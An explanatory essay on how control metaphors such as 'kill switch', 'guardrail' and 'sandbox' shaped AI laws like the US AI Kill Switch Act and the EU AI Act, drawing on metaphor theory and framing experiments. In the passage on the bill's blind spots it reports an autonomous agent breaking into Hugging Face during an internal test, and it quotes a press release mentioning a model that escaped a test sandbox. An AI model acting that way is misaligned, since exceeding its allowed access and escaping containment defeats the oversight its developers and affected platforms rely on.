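# How control metaphors shaped the drafting of AI legislation and standards

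## What control metaphors are and where they enter a legal text

Lawmakers often name rules for artificial intelligence after physical devices such as guardrails, kill switches, brakes, sandboxes and, occasionally, leashes. The legal text itself may use different words. On 23 July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill uses the words "kill switch" once, in its short title. The section that would create the duties is headed "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework with respect to certain technology". It covers a range of measures from slowing a system down to shutting it off, whereas a literal kill switch has only two positions.

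The switch metaphor may have helped shape those duties, or it may only have helped win support for them. Determining which requires some vocabulary and some knowledge of how legal texts work.

### Metaphors for AI and metaphors for its control

A metaphor calls one thing by the name of a different kind of thing that shares some feature with it. An analogy spells the comparison out, usually to explain or predict something. Legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* treats the two as roughly interchangeable, because people seem to reason with both in similar ways, and collects 55 of them for AI. They concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for and what it does to society. Each draws attention to different questions. Calling AI a tool raises questions about reliability and engineering, while calling it an agent raises questions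 about incentives and whether it does what the person it acts for wants. Comparing it to a brain brings in the vocabulary of neuroscience and can tempt people to credit the system with human traits.

A *control metaphor* is a word for a physical means of restraint, such as a guardrail or a leash, that people use to describe a way of governing AI. None of the 55 entries in Maas's list is a control metaphor. But control metaphors also imply a little about what AI is, because a leash needs an animal, a brake needs a vehicle, and a kill switch needs a machine that somebody can reach.

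Some control metaphors are so familiar that hardly anyone notices the comparison any more. To programmers, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it (a *technical sandbox*). Regulators use the same word for a scheme in which firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed (a *regulatory sandbox*). H.R. 9917 mentions "throttling" an AI system. The word comes from the valve in an engine, but a software engineer would read it as a plain technical term. So a law can contain a metaphor even if nobody used the comparison to reason about the subject.

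### The parts of a bill

A US federal bill has two titles. The long title describes the bill's purpose and comes before the clause that enacts the law, so it never becomes part of the law. The short title is the name people use, and it does become part of the law. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, explains that neither title creates a right, a duty or a penalty. A court may consult titles and headings when a clause is unclear, but it will not use them to override a clause that is plain. The metaphor in H.R. 9917 is therefore in one of the parts of a statute where words have the least legal force. According to the House's official record, the long title refers only to "a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology". If Congress passed the bill, the section heading would probably carry over into the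 United States Code, the official arrangement of federal law by subject, while the short title might appear only in a note.

Findings set out the circumstances that led Congress to act. They have no legal effect of their own, but a court may consult them when weighing two readings of a clause, and they can help show that Congress had the power to legislate. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for members, calls findings "generally unnecessary" in its *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) and asks members who want them to send in a draft. A metaphor in the findings is therefore more likely to come from the sponsor than from the drafter. H.R. 9917 has no findings.

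Definitions matter far more, because they fix a term's meaning even when it differs from everyday use. Killion gives the example of *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, a 2018 case about an employee who had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the federal regulator. The employee was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but the statute defined a whistleblower as someone who informs the regulator, and the Supreme Court applied that definition. If a law defined "kill switch", courts would likewise apply the definition rather than the image the term evokes. A metaphor can influence a court most when a drafter uses it in a duty without defining it, since courts in many countries, as Maas notes, read legal terms by their ordinary meaning.

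Drafters usually write duties with "shall" and discretionary powers with "may". Enforcement clauses specify what happens when someone ignores a duty, and without them a prohibition may change nothing. The *enforcement tools* available to an authority include fines, shutdown orders, audits and lawsuits. The clauses that create duties, powers and penalties make up the *operative text*. A measure's *label* is the name used for it in its title, in speeches or in the press.

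### Standards, guidance and the EU AI Act

A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out an agreed way of doing something. It binds nobody by itself, but a law can lend it force, for instance by treating firms that follow the standard as having met a legal requirement. The standards now in preparation for the EU's AI law are meant to turn its requirements into concrete processes and workflows, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. (The "standard" in the heading of H.R. 9917 is another thing, a requirement that the Department of Homeland Security would impose by rule.)

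Agencies issue guidance to tell the public how they interpret the law or plan to use their discretion. *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) explains that guidance lacks the force of law, unlike the "legislative rules" that agencies typically make after publishing a proposal and taking comments. Critics object that agencies can use guidance to bind people in practice without the accountability of that process. A metaphor may well enter guidance more easily than a statute, because guidance has a lighter procedure.

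The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sorts AI by risk, banning some practices and imposing heavy duties for "high-risk" systems. It covers *developers*, the firms that build AI models or systems (the Act's term is "providers"), and *deployers*, the organisations that use them, along with importers and distributors. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the law firm Cooley summarises in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Danish Standards, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, partly so that the technical standards can be ready first.

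### Five images and what they literally imply

The table describes each device literally. The rows for guardrails and leashes draw on *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025). The other three are based only on how people use the objects.

| Image | Who holds the control | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Nobody, once it is up; the builder chose where it stands | When a vehicle is about to leave the road | Confines the vehicle to a course fixed in advance |
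| Leash | The walker, who has to keep hold | All through the walk, and harder when the dog pulls | Confines the dog to a range, and steers it |
| Kill switch | Whoever can reach it, usually the operator | Once, after something has gone wrong | Stops the machine |
| Brake | The driver | Whenever the driver presses it, in ordinary traffic or in an emergency | Slows the vehicle, and can stop it |
| Sandbox | Whoever built the box and watches over it | From the start, before anything gets out | Confines play to the box, with freedom inside it |

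Coglianese and Crum base an argument on the column about who holds the control. A guardrail protects drivers without further human effort, whereas a leash protects passers-by only while somebody holds it. They match the guardrail with *prescriptive rules*, which fix in advance what firms must or must not do or what result they must reach. They match the leash with *management-based regulation*, which makes a firm write, follow and update its own plan for finding and reducing risks. The pairing is a proposal about how people ought to use the words, not a description of how politicians use them. Coglianese and Crum themselves say that "guardrails" has come to refer to virtually any proposal for governing AI.

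Speakers also mix the metaphors. In the press release for H.R. 9917, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsor wants kill switches, one supporter describes the bill as a braking system that will let American AI accelerate, and another wants hands on the wheel and a foot ready at the brake. The release also uses "guardrails" for protections that a deployed model may lack and "sandbox" for a test environment from which a model escaped. If a switch, a brake and a steering wheel suit the same bill about equally well, it is hard to believe that all three determined its contents, and quite possible that none did.

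### Four questions to ask of each metaphor

The literal meaning of an image therefore settles little about the law that bears its name. Four questions get further:

1. Where does the word stand: in the title, the findings, the definitions or the operative text, or only in speeches and the press?
2. Who must do what?
3. Who can enforce the duty, and with which tools?
4. What does the measure leave out?

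Drafters ask their own clients similar questions about duties and enforcement. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel asks to whom a policy applies, who will carry it out and what happens if people do not follow it. A vivid label can make these questions easy to skip. Klaassen and Frazier complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers want kill switches even though it remains unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The switch metaphor does not help settle these questions, because even a physical switch does not determine who may use it.

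A word's position in a legal text indicates its legal weight, not how much it influenced the drafting. Professional drafters translate metaphors into technical language. A sponsor can ask the drafting office for a kill switch and get back text about a "technical capability" to "stop inference" (stop the model from producing output). The metaphor may have influenced the provision before anyone wrote it. So a metaphor's absence from the operative text, or its presence in the title, is only weak evidence of whether it had any influence.

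A measure's *blind spot* is a risk, an actor or a stage of development that it does not cover. H.R. 9917 has one that might well have excluded the event its sponsors cited in its favour. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws), and it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties.

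### What would count as influence

Suppose a legislature hears about kill switches for a year and then requires developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Three kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in strength, would support the claim that the metaphor led to the requirement.

If a metaphor shaped a legal duty, it should at least appear before that duty in the *drafting history*, the sequence of versions, amendments and official statements through which a text reached its final form. A metaphor that first appears after the clauses are settled only describes what was already decided. But appearing earlier proves little, since many other possible influences will also have come before the duty.

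Evidence that a metaphor shaped a legal duty is stronger when the duty copies details of the image that nothing else called for. A requirement that developers be able to turn off a dangerous system does not meet this test, because anyone worried about a dangerous machine would ask for that without the metaphor. A requirement for a single, physical, instant off-control on software that runs in a dozen data centres would meet it, because those features belong to switches and fit the technology badly, so they probably came from the metaphor.

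The best evidence that a metaphor shaped a legal duty would be a case where two legislatures, or two drafts of one bill, used different metaphors for the same problem and imposed different duties. Such cases are hard to find. Legislatures that favour different metaphors are also likely to differ in their legal traditions and industries, and either might explain the difference in duties.

One rival to metaphor as a cause is the *borrowed template*, a legal design that drafters copy from an older field, such as the emergency stops of machinery law. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), which Killion discusses, the US Supreme Court noticed that a list of offences in one statute followed the section headings of an older chapter of the criminal code, in nearly the same words and in the same order. The Court would not say for certain that Congress had used the chapter as a template, but it gave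 the parallel weight, particularly because the headings already existed when Congress wrote the list. That standard seems about right for metaphors too, since a close match in detail and an earlier date support a claim of influence without proving it.

Another rival explanation is that interests, rather than metaphors, shaped the clause. Killion notes that agencies and interest groups sometimes supply legislative language, and a group that wants a certain clause will naturally pick a metaphor to go with it. The metaphor then fits the duty very well even though it did not cause the duty to be written.

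Incidents can mislead in the same way, because one alarming event may prompt both the metaphor and the law. Dates can help separate the two. Lieu's office presented H.R. 9917 as an answer to two recent incidents, one of them the Hugging Face breach, but the copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The breach may explain why the sponsors introduced the bill when they did, but it cannot explain the wording unless they had heard of it early. That might be why the bill's definition of an incident fits the breach so poorly.

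## Theories of how a metaphor could change a law

A metaphor can change a law only if it first changes how somebody thinks. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people constantly think and act by means of metaphors, and that the metaphors in their speech follow from this. Their best-known example is argument as war. English speakers attack a position, defend a claim and shoot down an objection, and they treat the other person as an opponent. In a culture that thought of argument as a dance, people would aim for a balanced performance, and an outsider might not recognise it as arguing. The evidence for the theory is mainly large groups of everyday expressions built on the same metaphor.

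Lakoff and Johnson also give a political example, President Jimmy Carter's description of the energy crisis as "the moral equivalent of war". Anyone who accepts the comparison can infer that there is a hostile foreign enemy, that energy comes before other priorities, and that the public has to make sacrifices. Lakoff and Johnson therefore call the metaphor a "license for policy change". Amory Lovins was arguing at the time that there was a choice between a "hard" path of fossil and nuclear power and a "soft" path of mostly renewable sources. Carter's metaphor obscured that choice because it left the existing idea of energy in place and reduced the question to how to get enough of it.

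The example explains how a metaphor could justify a policy, but it does not show that Carter would have chosen a different policy without the metaphor. A president who already wanted the public to make sacrifices had good reason to talk about war. Lakoff and Johnson nearly concede this when they write that people in power get to impose their metaphors.

Donald Schön applied a similar idea to social policy in *Generative metaphor* (1993), an essay that dates from 1979. He thought that setting the problem is usually harder than solving it. Officials who see a slum as a disease will want to remove it, while those who see it as a natural community will want to protect or restore it. More facts may not end the disagreement, because each side has already picked out the facts that suit its metaphor. As UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making* summarises the argument, a generative metaphor can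 be recognised by how obvious it makes the remedy seem. Schön proposed spelling out the metaphor so that people can check where the comparison fails.

Schön's theory needs some adjusting to fit control metaphors. "Disease" names a problem and leads people to a remedy, whereas "kill switch" names a remedy and implies that the problem is a dangerous machine that somebody within reach can stop while it is running. A legislator who starts from the remedy may never ask whether the danger takes that form. For example, if an employer's software rejects qualified applicants at a slightly higher rate for years, there is no particular moment when anyone would think to shut it off.

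### Five points of entry

If metaphors affect thinking, they could affect a law long before anyone drafts it. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI identifies five stages at which metaphors could have an effect, and the first is innovation. In the early 2000s, after General Motors had cancelled its EV1 electric car, describing electric vehicles as computers on wheels reportedly helped keep engineers interested in them. The second stage is research into a technology's effects, where a metaphor can influence which disciplines take part. For example, legal scholars engaged more with software code once people compared it to legal text.

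At the third stage, lawmakers decide which problems to take up. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause. Campaigners against "killer robots" had less success with this approach, so a vivid image does not guarantee a place on the agenda. At the fourth stage, lawmakers choose among policies. If they think of AI systems as products, product safety law seems the natural way to regulate them, even though it may miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not resemble consumer injuries.

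The fifth stage covers legislation and the courts. In lawsuits over AI image generators, plaintiffs have called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics of that description compare a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The first comparison suggests copyright infringement, and the second suggests fair use or no copyright issue at all. Judges have long worried about such comparisons. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that metaphors begin by liberating thought and "end often by enslaving it", a line that *Figurative Justice* (2026) quotes in its study of metaphors in Hindi judgments.

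Control metaphors seem most likely to matter at the third and fourth stages. Talk of kill switches could put shutdown on the agenda, and could then make a shutdown duty seem more natural than, say, a licence or a liability rule. Maas's stages don't show how likely this is. Maas mostly collects other scholars' arguments, and adds that the influence of metaphors is not absolute, citing an experiment in which metaphors for crime shifted opinion without reversing the majority.

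### Recent arguments about AI law

Several publications from 2026 apply the theory to AI law. In *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), Novelli, Floridi and colleagues use cognitive linguistics, a field Lakoff helped found, to examine the words "intelligence", "black box" and "hallucinations". They argue that such words affect how people understand risks and who gets authority, and that they create path dependence, in which early choices constrain later ones. "Black box" makes a spread-out system of people, data and software sound like a closed container. Regulators who think of it that way will ask for transparency about the model and may neglect how a company built and deployed it. "Hallucinations", a term borrowed from psychiatry, hides the fact that many errors are foreseeable results of design choices.

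The point about containers also applies to control metaphors. A kill switch suggests a single machine with a clear boundary, and a sandbox has walls by definition. But linguistic analysis can show only which assumptions a word encourages, so other evidence is needed to show whether a particular legislator made them.

Claire Boine (2026) uses historical evidence in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* to argue that stories, including public metaphors and experts' mental models, are central drivers of AI policy. One of the essay's two cases begins with the AI program AlphaGo, which defeated two of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. In July 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme. American commentators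 and officials then adopted the language of a new Cold War, which made export controls feel necessary and cooperation naive.

The sequence suggests that the metaphor had some influence, but there were other causes too. Canada had published a national AI strategy four months before China did, so such plans were already spreading. The American commission that recommended subsidies for chip factories also had a strategic reason to do so, because the country depended on a single manufacturer in Taiwan for most of its advanced chips.

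Boine's other case, the EU AI Act, is stronger. The Act's first draft followed a run of scandals about biased or faulty algorithms, including an Amazon recruiting tool that penalised women's résumés and a Dutch fraud-detection system that wrongly accused thousands of families. The resulting list of high-risk uses reads, in her words, "like a catalogue of the algorithmic scandals". ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and policymakers consulted researchers who worried about far more capable systems. Many of these researchers believed that models become more capable, and so more dangerous, as developers train them with more computation. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

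A threshold in units of computation suggests that a particular idea shaped the rule, because it would be hard to explain if nobody had believed that risk grows with computation. Boine also points out that companion chatbots can harm teenagers by simulating intimacy, yet they often run on models far below the threshold and do not appear among the high-risk uses. This gap fits her account. But the belief about computation is a forecast based on measurements, which is rather different from a metaphor. The people who held it also had access to the negotiations, and that access may explain the threshold just as well as the belief does.

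Some statutes describe AI tools as "making" consequential decisions. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that this wording blurs the difference between software producing an output and an institution deciding to act on it, which makes the institution's responsibility harder to see. It recommends that statutes use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems, reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and name whoever sets the thresholds. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, suggests that legislators describe software as deciding because the only vocabulary they have ready is the one for human thought, which companies' marketing keeps supplying.

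Most of the research that Brookings cites is about users who respond to computers as if they were people, not about how courts assign liability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more relevant finding by Petersen and Almor, that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility for a harm between the system and its creators. But a statute can describe machines as making decisions and still specify exactly who is liable. Brookings notes that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor, and it expects better wording to help only "at the margin".

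### Accounts that give the metaphor little or no role

One theory is that laws come from borrowed templates. A drafter who needs a clause about a dangerous technology can invent one, but it is quicker and safer to adapt one that courts have already interpreted and agencies know how to enforce. Maas supplies much of the case for this theory. Lawyers tend to see new disputes through existing categories. Extending an old law often takes less work than making a new one, and it avoids another argument about first principles.

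Boine describes the EU AI Act as fundamentally a product safety regulation, and its duties for importers and distributors support that description. Those roles make more sense for toys or lifts than for a model that customers use over the internet, and no control metaphor explains why the Act includes them.

A defender of the steering theory can reply that "AI is a product" is itself a metaphor, so the template account also relies on metaphor. This answers anyone who thinks that metaphors never matter, but it gives little support to the claim that control metaphors do. Once drafters have settled on product safety law, the duties come from that law, whether politicians talk of guardrails or brakes.

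In another account, a legal duty is the result of a bargain among companies, agencies, campaigners and legislators. They want different things, and the final clause is whatever enough of them could accept. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) describes the conditions for this bargaining in the EU. The technology sector spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other sector. Its firms know more about their systems than regulators do, which lets them present the arrangement they prefer as the neutral, technical one. Industry also helped produce the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

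The bargaining account best explains exemptions, thresholds and delays. A drafter cannot work out from the image of a kill switch how large a company must be before it needs one, or how many years it should have to install it, but someone who objected to the cost might well have views on both. These clauses often determine how much a law changes in practice, so even if a metaphor led drafters to include a duty in a bill, bargaining could determine nearly all of that duty's practical effect.

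Oleart and Flores Moleón study "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of a desirable future, and argue that firms gain influence partly by spreading the view that social problems have technical solutions. Their account combines ideas and interests rather than treating them as competing causes. On this account, a metaphor is one of the tools people bargain with. The pure bargaining account holds that the same parties with the same power would have reached about the same deal in any vocabulary.

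Finally, people may attach the label after the duties are settled, to sell the measure or to attack it. Oleart and Flores Moleón think that phrases such as "trustworthy AI" serve mainly to legitimise the regulators' authority. Digital Watch's *Beware the language of human flourishing in AI regulation* summarises the writer Matt Blaszczyk's complaint that humanist language is widespread in AI policy but often has no legal substance. Maas observes that a broad term like "ethical AI" lets people with different aims support the same programme. Opponents have labels too, such as the familiar "brake on innovation", which Boine wants to replace with a story about trust.

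A label chosen for effect can still influence later legislation. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) connects the way people talk about AI with the industry's dominance of research, but also argues that metaphors shape regulatory responses. For example, a senator's staff might attach "kill switch" to a finished bill because it sounds good on television. Even if the bill fails, a legislator elsewhere who has heard the phrase might ask a drafting office the following year to write a kill switch into a new bill.

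### What each account predicts

The accounts disagree most clearly about a case in which somebody renames a measure and nothing else changes.

| Account | What the drafting history should show | Effect of a new label alone |
|---|---|---|
| The metaphor steers | The image comes before the duty, and early drafts contain details peculiar to it | The duty changes to match the new image |
| Borrowed template | Definitions and structure match an older law, including parts that suit AI badly | None |
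| Bargaining | Duties, thresholds and exemptions move when a powerful party changes its position | None, if the parties and their power stay the same |
| Label attached afterwards | The label first appears around the announcement, and supporters and opponents use different ones | Support may change, but the settled duty does not |

Conversely, if a bill keeps its label through several versions while its duties shrink, the label cannot explain the change, but a template or a bargain might.

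A new label usually arrives together with new sponsors, new amendments or a new incident, any of which could also change the duty. Even if only the label changes at first, an unpopular name can lose a bill votes and force its sponsors to make concessions that change the duty. The details of the new duty would help distinguish the metaphor's influence from these concessions. If the metaphor influenced the drafting, the duty should take on features of the new image, whereas if the label only lost votes, the duty should change in the direction the objectors wanted.

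Some observations barely help to distinguish the accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that the label comes first in nine out of ten laws that a metaphor steered and in six out of ten that it did not. Finding the label first would then multiply the odds of steering by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which turns even odds into a probability of 60 per cent. A feature peculiar to the image could be stronger evidence. If it appeared in three out of ten steered laws and in only one out of fifty others, finding it would multiply the odds by 15.

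### What theory alone cannot establish

These theories are hard to refute in their most general form. Lakoff and Johnson hold that people are rarely conscious of their conventional metaphors. A legislator could therefore follow the image of a switch without using the word, so its absence from the record would not count against the theory. The bargaining account has a similar problem, because an analyst can usually find somebody who wanted whatever duty emerged. Each account becomes testable only when its defenders say in advance which duty, in which bill, would have been different.

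These theories also don't predict how large a metaphor's effect would be. A metaphor that sways a few undecided legislators might decide a close vote or make no difference, depending on how the others already planned to vote.

Maas's analogies, Schön's slum metaphors and the words that Novelli and colleagues examine describe what somebody proposes to govern, whereas control metaphors such as "guardrail" and "kill switch" describe how to govern it. The theories therefore don't establish whether people reason from control metaphors just as readily or hear them as loose names for "some rules" and "some way to stop it".

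More than one of these accounts can be true of the same law, and the order of events can vary. Drafters who think of AI as a product might copy the emergency stop provisions in machinery law, and a politician might then call the result a kill switch. Or the politician might ask for a kill switch first, and the drafters might then consult machinery law to learn how to write the provision. Both sequences would produce the same clause, so a researcher could distinguish them only with dated drafts and the testimony of those involved.

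## What experiments and text studies have found

An experiment can separate the effect of a metaphor from the effects of the sponsors, incidents and lobbying that usually come with it. Researchers give two groups texts that differ only in their metaphor and compare the policies each group prefers. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal wild beast or virus. People who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. If metaphors carry this reasoning over to crime, calling crime a beast should make people favour police and prisons, and calling it a virus should make them favour social reform.

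In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement and reform without knowing which version each student had read. Enforcement made up 74 per cent of the answers in the beast group and 56 per cent in the virus group. The metaphor shifted opinion by 18 percentage points, but most people in both groups still wanted enforcement. Only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

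A second experiment changed only one word and had nearly the same result, with 71 per cent of the beast group and 54 per cent of the virus group favouring enforcement. But many participants had asked for more police, who can prevent crime as well as punish it. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified these answers according to what each person thought police officers were for, support for enforcement fell to 59 per cent in the beast group and 37 per cent in the virus group, so by this count the metaphor changed which policy had a majority.

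Two other variations produced no effect. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without either metaphor. In the other, the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by influencing how people interpret what they read after it. If drafting works in a similar way, a label that a senator's staff attach to a finished bill should affect the duties the bill imposes less than one that was there from the start.

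### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that these experiments had no neutral version and no record of what people thought before they read the report. They followed up a later set of experiments from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which people chose from a list of policies. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime just "a problem", and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's preferences beforehand.

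The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The first had 253 Dutch participants, and the other three had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), reading about crime raised the Dutch average from 1.16 to 1.44 and the average in the first American experiment from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever word the report used. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect of the metaphor, so the fourth was made larger.

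*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2015 reply, depended largely on the classification of one of the five listed policies, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach." Both teams had counted it as enforcement, but its meaning seemed to have changed. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), 35 people rated it 59 on average in the earlier research, while 242 people rated it 37 on average in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified it as reform and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0 per cent of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of the virus group.

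The new ratings are a decent reason for reclassifying the policy, but under the old classification the same data show a significant effect in the opposite direction, with the virus group favouring enforcement more. The result is weak evidence because its direction depends on how one ambiguous policy is classified.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment without the disputed policy, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent in the virus group. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a test of whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, so a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in twelve if the metaphor had no effect. Party made a far bigger difference, with 70.7 per cent of Republicans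 and 48.8 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than party.

| Experiment | Task | Enforcement, beast group | Enforcement, virus group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| Same paper, one metaphorical word | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
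| Same paper, word seen only in a synonym task | Propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| Same paper, metaphor in the first sentence | Choose one of four issues to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| Same paper, metaphor in the last sentence | Choose one of four issues to investigate | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | Rank five policies (first choice) | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, disputed policy removed | Choose one of two policies | 61% | 53% |

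The gaps of 17 or 18 points all come from the earliest paper. A metaphor for crime probably shifts some people's preferences, but by considerably less than that paper suggests.

### The average effect

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also point to a small effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) compares metaphorical messages with literal ones and reports a correlation of 0.07 between the use of metaphor and attitude change. The choice between the two therefore accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in people's attitudes.

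Later experiments on political topics found similar results. Across 91 of them, published from 2000 to 2017 with 34,783 participants in total, the metaphorical version was on average 0.11 standard deviations more persuasive than the literal one. If half of the people who read a literal text supported a measure, about 54 per cent would support it after reading a metaphorical version. The true effect may be a little smaller, because studies in journals had larger effects on average than dissertations, conference papers and book chapters.

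The average also combines two kinds of experiment with different results. In some, researchers changed only a few metaphorical words, and the average effect was 0.04, enough to move support from 50 to just under 52 per cent. In others, they presented the whole subject through a metaphor, for example by covering an election as a game and focusing on who was ahead. The average effect in these was 0.22, enough to move support from 50 to about 59 per cent. Replacing "safety rules" with "guardrails" in a speech is a change of the first kind. The larger effect is harder to attribute to metaphor, because a report about who is ahead gives readers different information from a report about the candidates' policies.

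These averages come from comparing a metaphor with plain language. Politicians debating AI often choose between two metaphors, such as a brake and a leash, and two metaphors that suggest opposite responses could produce a larger difference. The beast and virus experiments are closer to that situation, though their later results are not much stronger.

In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) call linguistic framing powerful but say its effects are "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

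### Experiments on language about AI

In the most relevant AI experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers, about either language models or recommendation systems. The language-model text with human-like language said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other version said this of "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

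The human-like wording had little or no effect on the answers. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially, so the survey could detect a change of opinion after a single reading. Steen and colleagues found a similar pattern for crime, where reading about the subject changed people's views regardless of the metaphor used.

The result on responsibility fits poorly with Petersen and Almor's finding that calling an AI system an agent or an instrument changed how people divided the blame for a harm. Hou and colleagues varied the wording across several pages about AI in general and then asked about unrelated incidents. This design may be too indirect to produce the same effect. They also note that people encounter this language repeatedly over years, and that a single session cannot show the effect of such exposure.

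None of these experiments tests the words "guardrail", "kill switch" or "leash", and Hou and colleagues did not ask whether people wanted AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment on regulation, but that experiment varies the content of the proposals. Participants choose between two proposed rules that can differ in their purpose (safety or innovation), who develops them (government authorities or technology firms) and whether they apply nationally or internationally. Researchers could easily add the proposal's name as a fourth feature and see whether support for the same rule changes when it is called a guardrail rather than a kill switch.

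An experiment on COVID-19 policy comes closer to a control metaphor. *Firebreak, circuit break, or water break?* showed 203 Spanish participants descriptions of lockdowns based on metaphors of fighting, fire, machines or water. A circuit breaker, like a kill switch, is a device for cutting something off. But people had lived through lockdowns, whereas few have any experience of shutting down an advanced AI system.

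### What text studies can add

Text studies examine metaphors that politicians and journalists actually use, and they tend to reach bolder conclusions than experiments do. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compares analyses of political texts with studies that measure people's responses. The text analyses typically report strong effects in the direction of the metaphor, partly because they cover more negative and extreme metaphors than experiments do. Their methods may also contribute, because someone who analyses a speech can't compare its audience with one that heard the same speech without the metaphor.

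Comparing AI laws could show whether legislatures that use different metaphors also impose different duties. Reed (2025), in *Human like or a tool?*, proposes to compare the metaphors in the EU AI Act with those in the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and in particular to contrast "human-like" language with "tool" language, but has no results so far. Any difference would be hard to interpret, because the American act mainly organises and funds research while the European one regulates products, so their duties would differ whatever metaphors they used. The proposal also covers metaphors for AI rather than metaphors for controlling it.

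*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) classifies metaphors in a way that other researchers could use to compare texts. Stone grouped 685 metaphors from an existing database into themes, checked the themes against 82 studies of political language, and arrived at 49 "narrative frames", such as war, journey and machine. The paper illustrates how these frames might apply to AI policy. Talk of a race, for example, stresses speed and may encourage rushed decisions. But Stone argues only about what such language suggests, using invented or typical phrases as examples, and does not measure how often each frame appears in AI laws.

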